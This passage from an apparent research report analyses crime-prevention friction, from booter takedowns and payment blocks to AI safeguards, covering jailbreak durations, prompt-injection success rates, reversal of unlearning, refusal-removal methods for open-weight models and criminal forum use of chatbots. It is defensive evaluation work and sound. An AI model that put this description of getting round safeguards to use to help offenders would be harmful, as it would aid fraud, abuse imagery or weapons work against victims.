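Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, examined traffic through two internet providers and a major exchange point, where networks pass traffic to one another. They first bought attacks on their own equipment from four booters to learn what booter traffic looks like. After the website seizures, traffic to reflectors fell sharply. At the exchange point, packets sent to one type of reflector dropped to 22.5% of their earlier level. But the team found no significant fall in traffic from reflectors to victims or in the number of systems under attack. They concluded that seizing a booter's website leaves the reflectors in place for others to use. One of the seized booters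 had registered a spare domain six months earlier. Three days after the seizure, that domain was among the million most visited on the web, and the team's old login still worked there.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used data from decoy reflectors and the attack totals that booters reported to estimate that attacks ran 27% to 37% below the expected level for ten weeks. They suggest that Kopp and colleagues found less of an effect because that study covered only four months and did not adjust for the time of year.

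Another possible explanation is that attacks had already fallen before the seizures. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks were about 40% below trend in the preceding eight weeks, and link that dip to the sentencing of the creators of Mirai, a program that takes over household devices and uses them in attacks. Kopp and colleagues compared the weeks after the seizures with the weeks just before, so they would have seen little change even if attacks stayed a third below trend throughout. They also counted victims of large attacks through one type of reflector, whereas Collier and colleagues found that the fall was mainly in attacks through another type.

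This leaves open how much of the shortfall the seizures caused. Collier and colleagues identified periods when attacks fell significantly below the model's prediction and matched them to events in the news. They list about a dozen police actions and court cases, so some matches could be coincidence. Differences between countries are better evidence that the seizures reduced attacks. After the seizures, attacks on American addresses fell by 49%, while attacks on French addresses fell by only 1%. France has its own French-language booters, which the FBI had not targeted.

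The seizures had a clearer effect on the structure of the market. They closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of all attacks. The influx of customers from the closed sites overwhelmed some smaller ones. Growth resumed in March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. Collier and colleagues expected the concentration of the market to make the next takedown more damaging, but by 2022 the market had spread out again.

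In April 2018 police took down Webstresser, then the biggest booter (a service that sells denial-of-service attacks), and attacks fell by 21% for three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146% over four weeks. Collier and colleagues presume the increase was a reprisal. If so, takedowns can also cause some harm, though here it was brief.

### Making booters harder to find

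Customers can use a booter only if they can find one that works. In October 2016 Hack Forums closed the section where booters advertised and banned their adverts, after an FBI agent telephoned its owner. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks then ran 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks, a longer drop than followed any of the takedowns. The closure removed the place where customers compared booters and sellers reached new customers, but it did not shut down any booters. A replacement forum gained almost 800 members before it closed in 2018, and later imitators failed to attract users. Booters moved their advertising to separate Telegram and Discord channels, which newcomers would be less likely to find by chance.

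The 13 weeks are hard to interpret because any of several events shortly before the closure could have frightened customers or sellers. Police had arrested the operators of vDOS, a large booter, in September. Mirai's author had released the malware's code on Hack Forums, and a huge attack had disrupted Twitter and Netflix.

The NCA tried a cheaper measure. From late December 2017 to June 2018 it bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues say the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American addresses, setting both to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1, so attacks on Britain stopped growing for about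 six months. They began to grow again within a few months of the campaign's end.

The comparison assumes that attackers and victims are usually in the same country, which is plausible because many victims are gamers and attacks peak when people in the victim's time zone are awake. A British court also sentenced a 19-year-old for offences connected with vDOS in the month the campaign started. This is a more serious rival explanation, but it is unlikely to account for six months of flat numbers, because Collier and colleagues found that attacks on Britain dipped for only three weeks after the sentence. The result still comes from one campaign in one country, and Vu and colleagues found mixed short-term effects when police in other European countries ran similar adverts.

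Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked by keeping new users out, because the number of attacks stopped growing but did not fall. They argue that many customers believed booters were legal and harmless, and that the adverts corrected this belief. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, the adverts removed an excuse. Removing an excuse would not deter a fraudster who already knows that fraud is a serious crime, but it could deter a teenager who thinks a fake nude image of a classmate is a joke.

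The NCA asked Google at least 25 times between April and August 2024 to remove booters from its search results. Vu and colleagues report that booters have now almost disappeared from search engines, but nobody has yet isolated the effect on attacks.

### Cutting off payments

A business that sells online needs a way to be paid, and that can be much harder to replace than a website. Around 2010, for example, shops that used spam email to advertise medicines, replica watches and pirated software could buy web addresses in bulk for under a dollar each and choose from thousands of hosting companies, but their card payments went through very few banks. Researchers bought goods from these shops and traced 76 of the transactions to 13 banks. Three banks served the sellers of more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam the researchers had collected.

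The banks were a choke point because they were both few and hard to replace. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains, but a shop that lost its domain could buy another within minutes. Opening a new merchant account took at least five days, and often weeks, and the payment company might hold back part of the shop's takings. Over the following four months, many of the shops changed banks, but they mostly moved among the same 13, and only one new bank appeared. This is evidence that replacing a bank was difficult, but it does not show what would have happened to sales if card companies had refused to deal with those banks.

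*Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) tested the effect of payment blocks on 23 booters that accepted PayPal. In mid-2014 the researchers began reporting the booters' accounts to PayPal, which froze the accounts it found to be breaking its rules, along with any money in them. The average life of an account fell from a little over a week to about three and a half days. The share of booters able to take PayPal on a given day fell from 70–80% to about 50% within two days, and later to 10–30%. Seven of the 23 closed. Booters are unstable businesses and the study had no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway.

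Most of the rest switched to other payment methods, such as Bitcoin, with little trouble, but their customers found the change harder. Krebs on Security (2015), a security news site, reported that booters which moved to Bitcoin lost a large share of their active customers. A leaked database let later studies measure this at the booter vDOS. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) found that vDOS earned over $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. According to Collier and colleagues' summary of that work, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that vDOS's income fell from a peak of over $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted to just over $20,000 in its last full month.

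The other 89% did not necessarily all stop buying attacks. Some may have gone to a booter that still took PayPal, and others may have been about to cancel anyway. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, likewise found that people who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to move to Bitcoin. Neither result includes a count of attacks across the whole market, so neither gives an estimate of d. They do show that s can be large enough to matter online, since most customers did not switch to Bitcoin even though obtaining it in 2015 took only some time and knowledge.

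The payment block hurt vDOS but did not close it. Its running costs were so low that it probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators in 2016. The measure could also work well only once, because booters now rely on cryptocurrency, which no single company can freeze the way PayPal froze booters' accounts.

### Closing whole markets

Darknet markets, which sell mostly illegal drugs on hidden websites, have recovered much faster than booters. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) measured the money sent to and from the markets' cryptocurrency addresses. After a market closed, total trade across all markets dropped and then took an average of nine days to recover, with a median of three. Despite repeated closures, weekly trade grew from 2014 to the end of 2019.

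After AlphaBay closed in July 2017, activity jumped at two rivals, Hansa and Dream Market, as users moved there. The Dutch police had already secretly taken control of Hansa and were watching the new arrivals. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) records that forum posts about Dream Market peaked a week after the police closed Hansa too. Forum posts are only a rough sign of trade, but they fit the pattern in the payments. Running Hansa gave the police information about its users but did not stop buyers from trying the next market.

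Collier and colleagues cite research on Onymous, an earlier operation against several markets. It found that there were fewer active dealers for about two months afterwards, that purchases fell less, and that neither change lasted. Collier and colleagues also cite a study that found revenue at drug markets rose after publicity about harsh sentences, perhaps because the publicity worked as advertising.

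Drug buyers and dealers probably moved faster than booter customers because, as with methamphetamine and OxyContin, their motive returns every day. The gap also reflects what the researchers measured, since trade can return to its old level even if many small buyers leave, as long as the large ones stay.

Botnets are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) used download records from 12 million computers to follow three malware operations that police and security companies targeted in 2015. The operators of all three either moved or carried on in defiance. The same paper describes an earlier study of spam from internet providers' networks, which found that most botnet takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks. The effects lasted longest when the authorities also seized equipment.

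### Replacement time and repetition

A block is more effective the longer offenders take to replace what they lost and the sooner someone blocks the replacement. If replacing a site or payment account takes r days and the replacement then works for t days, offenders are without one for r/(r + t) of the time. The booters that returned in December 2022 typically took about a day to do so, and the next seizures came 142 days after the first, so the typical returning site was offline for less than 1% of that period. The booters that PayPal targeted could not accept PayPal payments 63% of the time, up from 20% before the reports began.

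Police need months to gather evidence and obtain court orders, often in several countries, whereas the researchers working with PayPal used automated programs to check each booter's payment page and spot new accounts. Two booters still avoided long interruptions by constantly changing accounts, and one of them used 22 after the reports began. Even these two lost time and had money frozen, whereas a new domain costs very little.

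The formula understates the effect of the seizures because it measures only whether a site was online. A replacement domain restores the site but doesn't bring back customers who had bookmarked the old address or who wonder whether the police run the new one. Sites therefore took longer to regain search visibility and trust than to replace their domains.

Repetition matters because the gains are temporary. If a takedown cuts attacks by 30% for six weeks, doing it once a year lowers the annual total by about 3.5%, and doing it every three months lowers it by about 14%. That assumes every takedown works as well as the first. The May 2023 seizures were less effective, although they were also much smaller. In December 2024 the police seized another 27 booters and identified 300 users for further action. Vu and colleagues argue that such operations are most useful just before Christmas and school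 holidays, when demand for attacks peaks and a few weeks of disruption prevents more of them.

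## Controlled experiments on friction and AI safeguards

Researchers cannot choose when the police seize a booter, so other events can always explain part of what follows. In an experiment, they randomly assign who meets the obstacle, so a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the obstacle. Experiments are less realistic, however, because most of the relevant ones are short, use proxy tasks, and stop well before any harm occurs.

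### Warnings on a fake website

The simplest obstacle is a message on the screen. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, the Australian researchers Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) tested warnings with a honeypot, a website built as bait to observe visitors' behaviour. The site, GetFit, was a functioning men's fitness site with articles and real advertisements. Among these, the researchers placed a fake advert for "barely legal" pornography, which is legal material that they used as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material. They randomly sent the 419 people who clicked on it either straight to the fake pornography site's entrance page or to one of four full-screen warnings. They then measured whether each visitor clicked "enter". Anyone who did saw a notice that the site was closed for maintenance.

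The next trial concerned an offence closer to AI misuse. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised free pornography to men in exchange for uploading their own sexual picture of a woman. The warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One group also saw a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and being arrested. The table gives the main results, with those for the earlier trial taken from the CrimeSolutions review.

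| Trial | What visitors saw | Visitors | Clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, 2017–2019 | No warning | 100 | 73% |
| | Warning that viewing may lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| Image-sharing site, 2019–2020 | No warning | 102 | 60% |
| | Text warning | 177 | 43% |
| | Text warning with animation | 249 | 38% |

The warnings cut entries by 28% to 37%, and the animation had no statistically significant additional effect. A warning raises C by adding a click and increasing the risk the visitor perceives. This was enough to stop roughly a third of those who would have gone ahead, because their B − C was close to zero. The samples were modest, so the text warning's effect, estimated at 17 percentage points, could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 29.

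The figures also show why counting refusals exaggerates what a safeguard prevents. Of the 177 men who saw the text warning, 79 turned back at once. But 40% of the unwarned men also gave up, so about 106 of the 177 would have clicked "enter" without the warning, compared with the 76 who did. The warning prevented about 30 entries, not 79. Likewise, some of the people an AI model refuses would have dropped the idea anyway.

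The researchers recorded only clicks and IP addresses, so a man who left GetFit and found a similar site a minute later counts as deterred. Prichard and colleagues argue that the warning about underage images also put off men who were merely curious about the site, an effect they call diffusion of benefits. Without data on what the men did next, displacement is just as possible. CrimeSolutions rates the warnings "effective" at reducing access to child sexual abuse material, but two trials that measured clicks on a legal substitute cannot establish that.

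The men were also likely to be opportunistic. They had come to read about fitness, and fewer than 2% of visitors clicked on the image-sharing advert. Someone who goes looking for such a site has shown more commitment. The trials could not recruit under-18s, although much sharing of intimate images happens among teenagers. Prichard and colleagues expect the warning to work on 15- to 17-year-olds because it states a fact about the law, but they also cite a 2011 study in which adolescents rated a threat to call the police as less effective than adults did.

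### The time it takes to defeat a safeguard

A model's refusal is a bigger obstacle than a warning because the user cannot click past it. Researchers usually test such safeguards by timing how long skilled people take to get around them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of this work. The institute's testers looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, and found one in every system they tested. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours.

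That comparison rests on two models and one subject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' (2025) update to the *International AI Safety Report* explains why biology may be unusual. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added stronger protections after their own tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards against fake nude images or phishing emails may not have improved at the same rate. The Institute reports the increase only for certain models and types of request.

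Only the person who finds a jailbreak has to spend several hours of expert time on it, because others can copy it with almost no effort. The formula for repeated takedowns, r/(r + t), gives the share of time offenders are without a working jailbreak, where r is the time needed to find one and t is the time it works before the provider closes it. If r is seven hours and the provider takes a month to close each jailbreak, offenders are without one about 1% of the time. If the provider closes each one after a day, the share rises to 23%. If r is only ten minutes, the share stays below 1% even with daily repairs. Combining a harder safeguard with quicker repairs therefore keeps offenders out for much more of the time than either does alone.

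Another measure is the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of tries. Bengio and colleagues use figures that AI developers reported on prompt injections (inputs written to get round a model's safeguards) against models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Success rates fell slightly over the period, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If each try had an equal and independent chance, that would be about 7% per try, so a test that allowed only one try would show the same safeguard blocking about 93% of attacks.

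Offenders can defeat an API safeguard or switch to another model, so the safeguard adds only as much friction as the easier option. Increasing the time it takes to defeat the safeguard from minutes to hours helps only until switching becomes easier.

### Undoing safeguards in open-weight models

Attacks on an open-weight model have no time limit, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. The relevant measure of its safeguards is how much extra training it takes to remove them.

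Some safeguards take very little effort to undo. Developers have tried "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress harmful knowledge and make it hard to restore. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers reversed it by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. This still takes skill, but only one person has to succeed, since that person can publish the altered model.

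Filtering the training data happens earlier, so the model never learns the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on filtered data, and Bengio and colleagues conclude from recent evidence that filtering protects open-weight models more robustly than later changes do. An offender has to teach the model the missing ability, which takes far more text and computing than uncovering something the model already knows.

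Filtering training data seems to suit complex harms, such as help with making weapons, better than simple ones, such as offensive text. There is hardly anything to filter for the grandparent scam, because an offender needs only a convincing voice and a plausible story. Developers also struggle to find every harmful passage in the enormous datasets they use to train leading models. Filtering also does nothing about unfiltered models already in circulation.

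### What AI help adds for novices

The value of a capability restriction depends on how much AI helps the people who use it. If AI multiplies an offender's chance of success by R, a restriction that nobody could get around would lower that chance by a fraction of 1 − 1/R. Trials that give AI to some participants and not others estimate R. Most of the large trials concern biology and use harmless questions or proxy tasks instead of real weapons work.

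Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied desk-based work. Ten people without a science background answered difficult biology questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, did longer coding tasks either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with expert scores. With an R of 4.16, a perfect restriction would remove 76% of the correct answers.

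Existing safeguards were far from perfect. In the same trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse. This figure is self-reported, and some participants had experience testing AI models. They could also use models from several companies, so a refusal from one hindered them very little. The study has other weaknesses, including that few people answered most of the question sets and that everyone knew which condition they were in.

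A laboratory trial gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests, so the trial shows how much help a restriction could take away from someone with nearly unrestricted access.

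Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researcher Luca Righetti helped lead the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI's success at answering questions was a poor guide to what beginners could do in the lab with its help.

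The trial may have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and among those who learned to keep human cells alive, the AI group did so about six days sooner on average. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated an R of 1.42 for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A perfect restriction would lower success by 30% if R is 1.42 and by 62% if R is 2.62. If R is 0.74, the AI hindered novices and the restriction would help them.

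Some of the help AI provided was available elsewhere. Of the participants without AI, 55% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 69% of those with it, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Assembling DNA and producing the virus remained difficult for both groups.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks to answer that question. They focused on the DNA task, which requires participants to choose the right materials and method before doing any work by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 asked for materials. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of these as asking for the correct ones, but many had asked for several and then used the wrong combination. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. So 31 people failed at choosing the materials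 and method, often after bad advice from the AI, and 17 failed in the laboratory with a sound plan.

If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so R is probably larger now than in the summer of 2025. The 17 people who failed despite a sound plan are better evidence of a lasting obstacle.

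Hong and colleagues also left out the steps before the laboratory work. They gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from, whereas a real plotter would have to obtain both without arousing suspicion. DNA order screening applies at that stage. The trial therefore cannot show whether AI makes those steps easier, or by how much.

### An experiment that would measure switching

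These designs have different limitations. The GetFit visitors did not know they were being watched, so they behaved naturally, but most of what they tried to do was legal. The AI Security Institute uses specialists who simulate criminals. The novices in the biology trials were paid volunteers who could not profit from a crime and did not risk arrest, so their persistence may be a poor guide to an offender's. Offenders' forum posts about safeguards are more direct evidence of their motives.

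Most of the tests also end too early to detect displacement. The GetFit trials stopped when a visitor turned back or clicked "enter", and the jailbreak tests measured the time to a first success, not how long that success lasted. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues let people move freely between several companies' models. But neither team randomized whether a model refused, so their results cannot show how a refusal affects what people do next.

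Researchers could extend GetFit at little cost by showing every visitor a second advert later, for a similar site with no warning, and comparing how often warned and unwarned men clicked on it. More clicks from the warned men would suggest displacement, and fewer would suggest diffusion. The comparison would understate displacement, though, because the first site never opens, so the unwarned men would be looking for a substitute too. It would also miss anyone who left GetFit altogether. Prichard and colleagues note that before running future experiments, researchers must establish whether they can ethically collect more data about people who have not agreed to take part.

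A fuller test needs consenting participants and a harmless task that a safeguard would refuse. For example, researchers could pay volunteers to produce a recording of a fixed script imitating a consenting actor's voice. Each volunteer could use a commercial voice tool, install an open-weight model, or find a human mimic. For half of them, chosen at random, the commercial tool would refuse to copy the actor's voice. The researchers would also vary the payment at random, so that some volunteers had little reason to persist and others a strong one. They would count every recording finished over several weeks, whichever route produced it.

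Let A be the share of volunteers who finish with the commercial tool and O the share who finish by any other route, with 0 for the group without the safeguard and 1 for the group with it. The displaced fraction is then

d = (O₁ − O₀) ÷ (A₀ − A₁)

If the safeguard cuts success with the commercial tool from 60% to 20%, while success by other routes rises from 10% to 30%, then d is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 and total success falls from 70% to 50%. Measuring only the commercial tool would show a fall of 40 points, twice the fall in total success. With 200 people in each group, the estimate of d would be accurate to within about 0.2 either way, which is enough to distinguish a safeguard that mostly works from one that mostly shifts people to other routes. Analyzing the results separately for low and high payments would show how quickly d rises with commitment.

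A third group could test an opportunity measure. The voice tool would not refuse its members' requests, but to collect their payment they would have to pass an identity check and wait a day, or use a less convenient collection point instead. Researchers could then compare the two approaches by total success, using the same pool of volunteers, task and rewards. The experiment would still measure the effort and skill needed to switch better than it would measure the fear of arrest, because volunteers know they will not be prosecuted.

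## Observed use of AI by offenders on forums and commercial services

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, offenders are trying to commit real crimes, and they leave traces when a safeguard gets in their way. They complain on hacking forums, buy and sell tools, steal other people's accounts, and sometimes return to the company that refused them. Nobody collected these traces to measure displacement, but they give some idea of where blocked offenders go.

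### Reading 97,895 forum threads

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) carried out the first large study of what offenders write about AI, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They kept every thread that contained one of these words and began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, or later. That left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

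Two of the researchers read samples of the threads. They took 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across 122 topics that a computer program had identified. They also used a small open-weight model to flag threads about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. The model flagged 2,603 threads. One of the two researchers then went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

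The flagged threads made up less than 3% of the total, and about a fifth of them had nothing to do with the subject. They were long and detailed, so someone who read only those would conclude that the forums were full of criminals programming with AI. The random threads showed that other uses, such as filling spam websites with text, were much more common. The study's conclusions are the judgement of two experienced readers rather than a count of successes and failures.

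In 2026 the team extended the collection to 10 July, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 from the new sample.

### Little gain for beginners

Until late 2024, sellers advertised chatbots for criminals on most major forums. WormGPT was the best known. Many members asked for free access, but hardly any described doing anything useful with the chatbots, and reviewers complained that the chatbots' code did not work unless an expert corrected it. The people behind one chatbot withdrew it and admitted that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, which anyone could match with a well-known jailbreak or the same free model. Hughes and colleagues found that talk of these products had declined since early 2024. They also cite a smaller study of 160 threads by Benoît Dupont and two co-authors that also found very little successful use of custom-made criminal chatbots.

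The products have not disappeared, but some buyers get much less than advertised. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper article from 1 December, describes how the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of a service marketed as hacker AI. The service ran an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without restrictions, and answered questions by summarising public articles on cybersecurity. The advertised tools for scanning networks and generating viruses that change their own code did not exist. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid. One leaked service may not be typical, but the forum reviews describe much the same thing.

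Beginners who used mainstream chatbots did little better. Forum members explained that users have to know what to ask for and recognise mistakes in the answer. When one member posted instructions for using DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to disguise malware, another replied that a security analyst facing such work could finish the day's job in an hour. Beginners also needed AI less than outsiders tend to assume, because the forums already supply ready-made attack scripts, some of them free.

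Experienced programmers said that AI saved them time, mostly on routine code and often in their lawful jobs. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new software flaw or significantly improve malware. They also found no one selling AI tools to run booters or networks of infected computers, although software could do much of that work. They argue that if such tools worked well, someone would be selling them.

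AI caught on in trades that already relied on automation and earned very little per victim or click. Forum members used it to write spam websites, run fake social media accounts, produce e-books and chat with the targets of romance scams. One seller of sexual content wrote in early 2025 that he answered customers in a cloned voice and, if they had doubts, appeared on video calls with a computer-generated face. Others thought the opportunity was already closing, because some lonely customers now preferred to knowingly talk to a chatbot, and the rest had grown suspicious and would pay more for proof that a person was real.

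Apart from discussing news stories, forum users say almost nothing about voice fraud such as grandparent scams. Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups carry out this fraud elsewhere, so their finding of little change does not cover it.

### Jailbreaks that last a week

In 2023 and much of 2024, members could get mainstream chatbots to break their rules without much trouble. From late 2024 they became frustrated because working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some members recommended DeepSeek because it refused less often. Others turned to older open models that they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working, but they found these models slower and less capable, and running them required expensive hardware.

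These complaints help show how the offline route affected each term in the condition for displacement, B′ − C′ − s > 0. The reward B′ was lower because the model gave poorer answers, the running cost C′ was higher because the user had to supply the computer, and s included the work of setting it up. The offline route was therefore a poor substitute at the time, and offenders who expected only a small gain had reason to give up.

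The posts also indicate how long a jailbreak lasts, which the AI Security Institute's tests do not measure. If a jailbreak lasts five days, an expert who needs seven hours to find the next one is without a working method about 6% of the time. A beginner who has to wait three days for somebody else to publish one is without it 38% of the time. The same safeguard therefore hinders the beginner much more than the expert.

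Hughes and colleagues praise AI safeguards, which they acknowledge is an odd result for a critical paper. They regard much of the talk about dangerous AI as hype that attracts investors and encourages rules favouring large firms. But they argue that someone who wants to build a criminal business on an AI model needs a method that keeps working long enough to automate it and find customers. A jailbreak that fails after a few days won't support that, even if another turns up the following week. Collier and Thomas, who had earlier studied booter takedowns, see the same benefit in repeated disruption that never fully succeeds.

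They also note that in 2023 one member was charging $1 for a fake nude picture, which suggests that customers could not easily make one themselves, and they propose tracking such prices to see whether safeguards are working. But if a customer can buy a way round a safeguard for a dollar, the safeguard adds at most about a dollar to that customer's costs, plus the risk of dealing with a criminal.

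There are two reasons for caution about the team's conclusion. First, safeguards may not be the main reason for the low uptake. Criminal chatbots had few restrictions but still gave beginners little help, and ready-made scripts met most of the beginners' needs. Those chatbots ran on weak models, however, so their failure does not show how much a beginner could do with a leading model that never refused. Second, people who discover a good jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret, because the provider can block it once it is public. A shortage of published jailbreaks is therefore better evidence about beginners than about skilled offenders. Hughes and colleagues agree that safeguards do not deter motivated attackers.

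### The turn to mainstream coding tools in 2026

In January 2026, forum members began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for programming in large numbers, as lawful software developers were also doing. The forum members mostly wanted ordinary code, such as websites and administrative tools, for illegal businesses. A request for a customer database looks the same whoever makes it, so no jailbreak is necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about phishing, and it also applies to the routine software that criminal businesses use.

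Even so, the change brought members little money. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools, and people who finished a program often found no buyers because everyone else could now make one too. Prices for software work fell. Members who did want forbidden help described increasingly complicated methods. One that circulated in the spring of 2026 required two companies' models and separate software.

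Forum members resold accounts on the main chatbots, asked how to return after a ban, and looked for cheap premium subscriptions because they kept reaching their usage limits. By 2026, many offers of discounted Claude access were scams. Like the National Crime Agency's fake booters, these scams give customers a reason to distrust the market, which adds friction without any company having to pay for it.

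### Uncensored open models and who uses them

The forum posts suggest modest demand for unrestricted models, but the supply is large. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. They defined an uncensored model as one that lacks the filtering and training that would stop it from producing harmful content. Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models in mid-2024, too many to test one by one, so the team traced how models were related. They reasoned that a model derived from an uncensored one, or trained on data stripped of refusals, is probably uncensored too. Starting from 1,218 known examples, their program identified 11,598. The team tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

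The team also measured the effects of the alterations. Further training on suitable data raised the share of harmful test requests that a model answered from 21% to 78%. A less resource-intensive method, which removes the internal activity that produces refusals, raised it from 13% to 68%. Scripts for the second method are publicly available.

The headline numbers overstate the connection with crime. Nearly three-quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of others, which leaves about 2,950. Lin and colleagues report that 25 models have passed a million downloads each, and one, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has passed 19 million. But Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a general-purpose model that developers build on, and it counts as uncensored because Mistral released it without filters. Most of its downloads probably had nothing to do with harm. When the team sorted the models by advertised purpose, they found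 3,446 for sexual role-play and 413 for help with offensive cybersecurity.

The services built on these models show a similar pattern. The team found 52 websites that used at least one uncensored model. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. Of 229 free programs that used such models, 14 had a purpose the team considered malicious, and none of those was for hacking. Some of the role-play services are themselves harmful. One, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists reported that it hosted prompts describing child sexual abuse.

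On the forums, the team collected 16,106 listings by searching for the names of uncensored models, and 32 remained after they removed false matches. Twenty advertised services. In the other twelve, experienced members explained how to run an uncensored model at home instead of paying for something like WormGPT, and one of them supplied a script. These guides matter more than their number suggests, because each one makes it easier for every reader to switch away from paid services. The count of 32 is a minimum, since the search would miss sellers who rename their models, as Muah.AI had done.

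The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Lin and colleagues mainly measured availability, while Hughes and colleagues looked at whether people said the tools helped them. An uncensored model that writes poor malware is easy to obtain but of little use to a thief. For sexual text or images, an older model may be good enough, and in those cases easy access does undermine restrictions on the leading models.

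It is uncertain how long poor model quality will protect potential victims. The Russian researchers in the Kommersant article estimate that open models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after 5 to 13 months. If so, offline models better than those that disappointed forum members in 2025 have already been released.

### Abuse reports before and after ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, reached a more alarming conclusion by a different method. They took weekly counts from two websites where people report abuse and looked for a change when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first site, AbuseIPDB, lists internet addresses involved in attacks, and its data for January 2022 to October 2023 contain 464 million entries. The second, Chainabuse, collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. Their model for each series was

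reports in a week = β₀ + β₁ × (weeks since the start) + β₂ × (1 after the release, otherwise 0) + β₃ × (weeks since the release)

The coefficient β₂ measures a sudden jump at the release, and β₃ measures any later change in the trend. For AbuseIPDB, β₂ was 1.12 million reports a week, which put reports about 24% above the level the earlier trend predicted. For Chainabuse, it was 722 a week. Both jumps were statistically significant.

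Chainabuse reports then kept climbing, by about 10 a week faster than before, while on AbuseIPDB the change in trend (β₃) was −16,670 reports a week. Luu and Samuel describe this decline as trivial beside the jump of 1.12 million, but it accumulates each week. Over the 48 weeks to the end of their data, it would remove about 790,000 of the 1.12 million, leaving reports only about 6% above the old trend. The decline was not statistically significant, so the true decline could have been smaller or larger, but either way the data do not establish a lasting rise in attacks.

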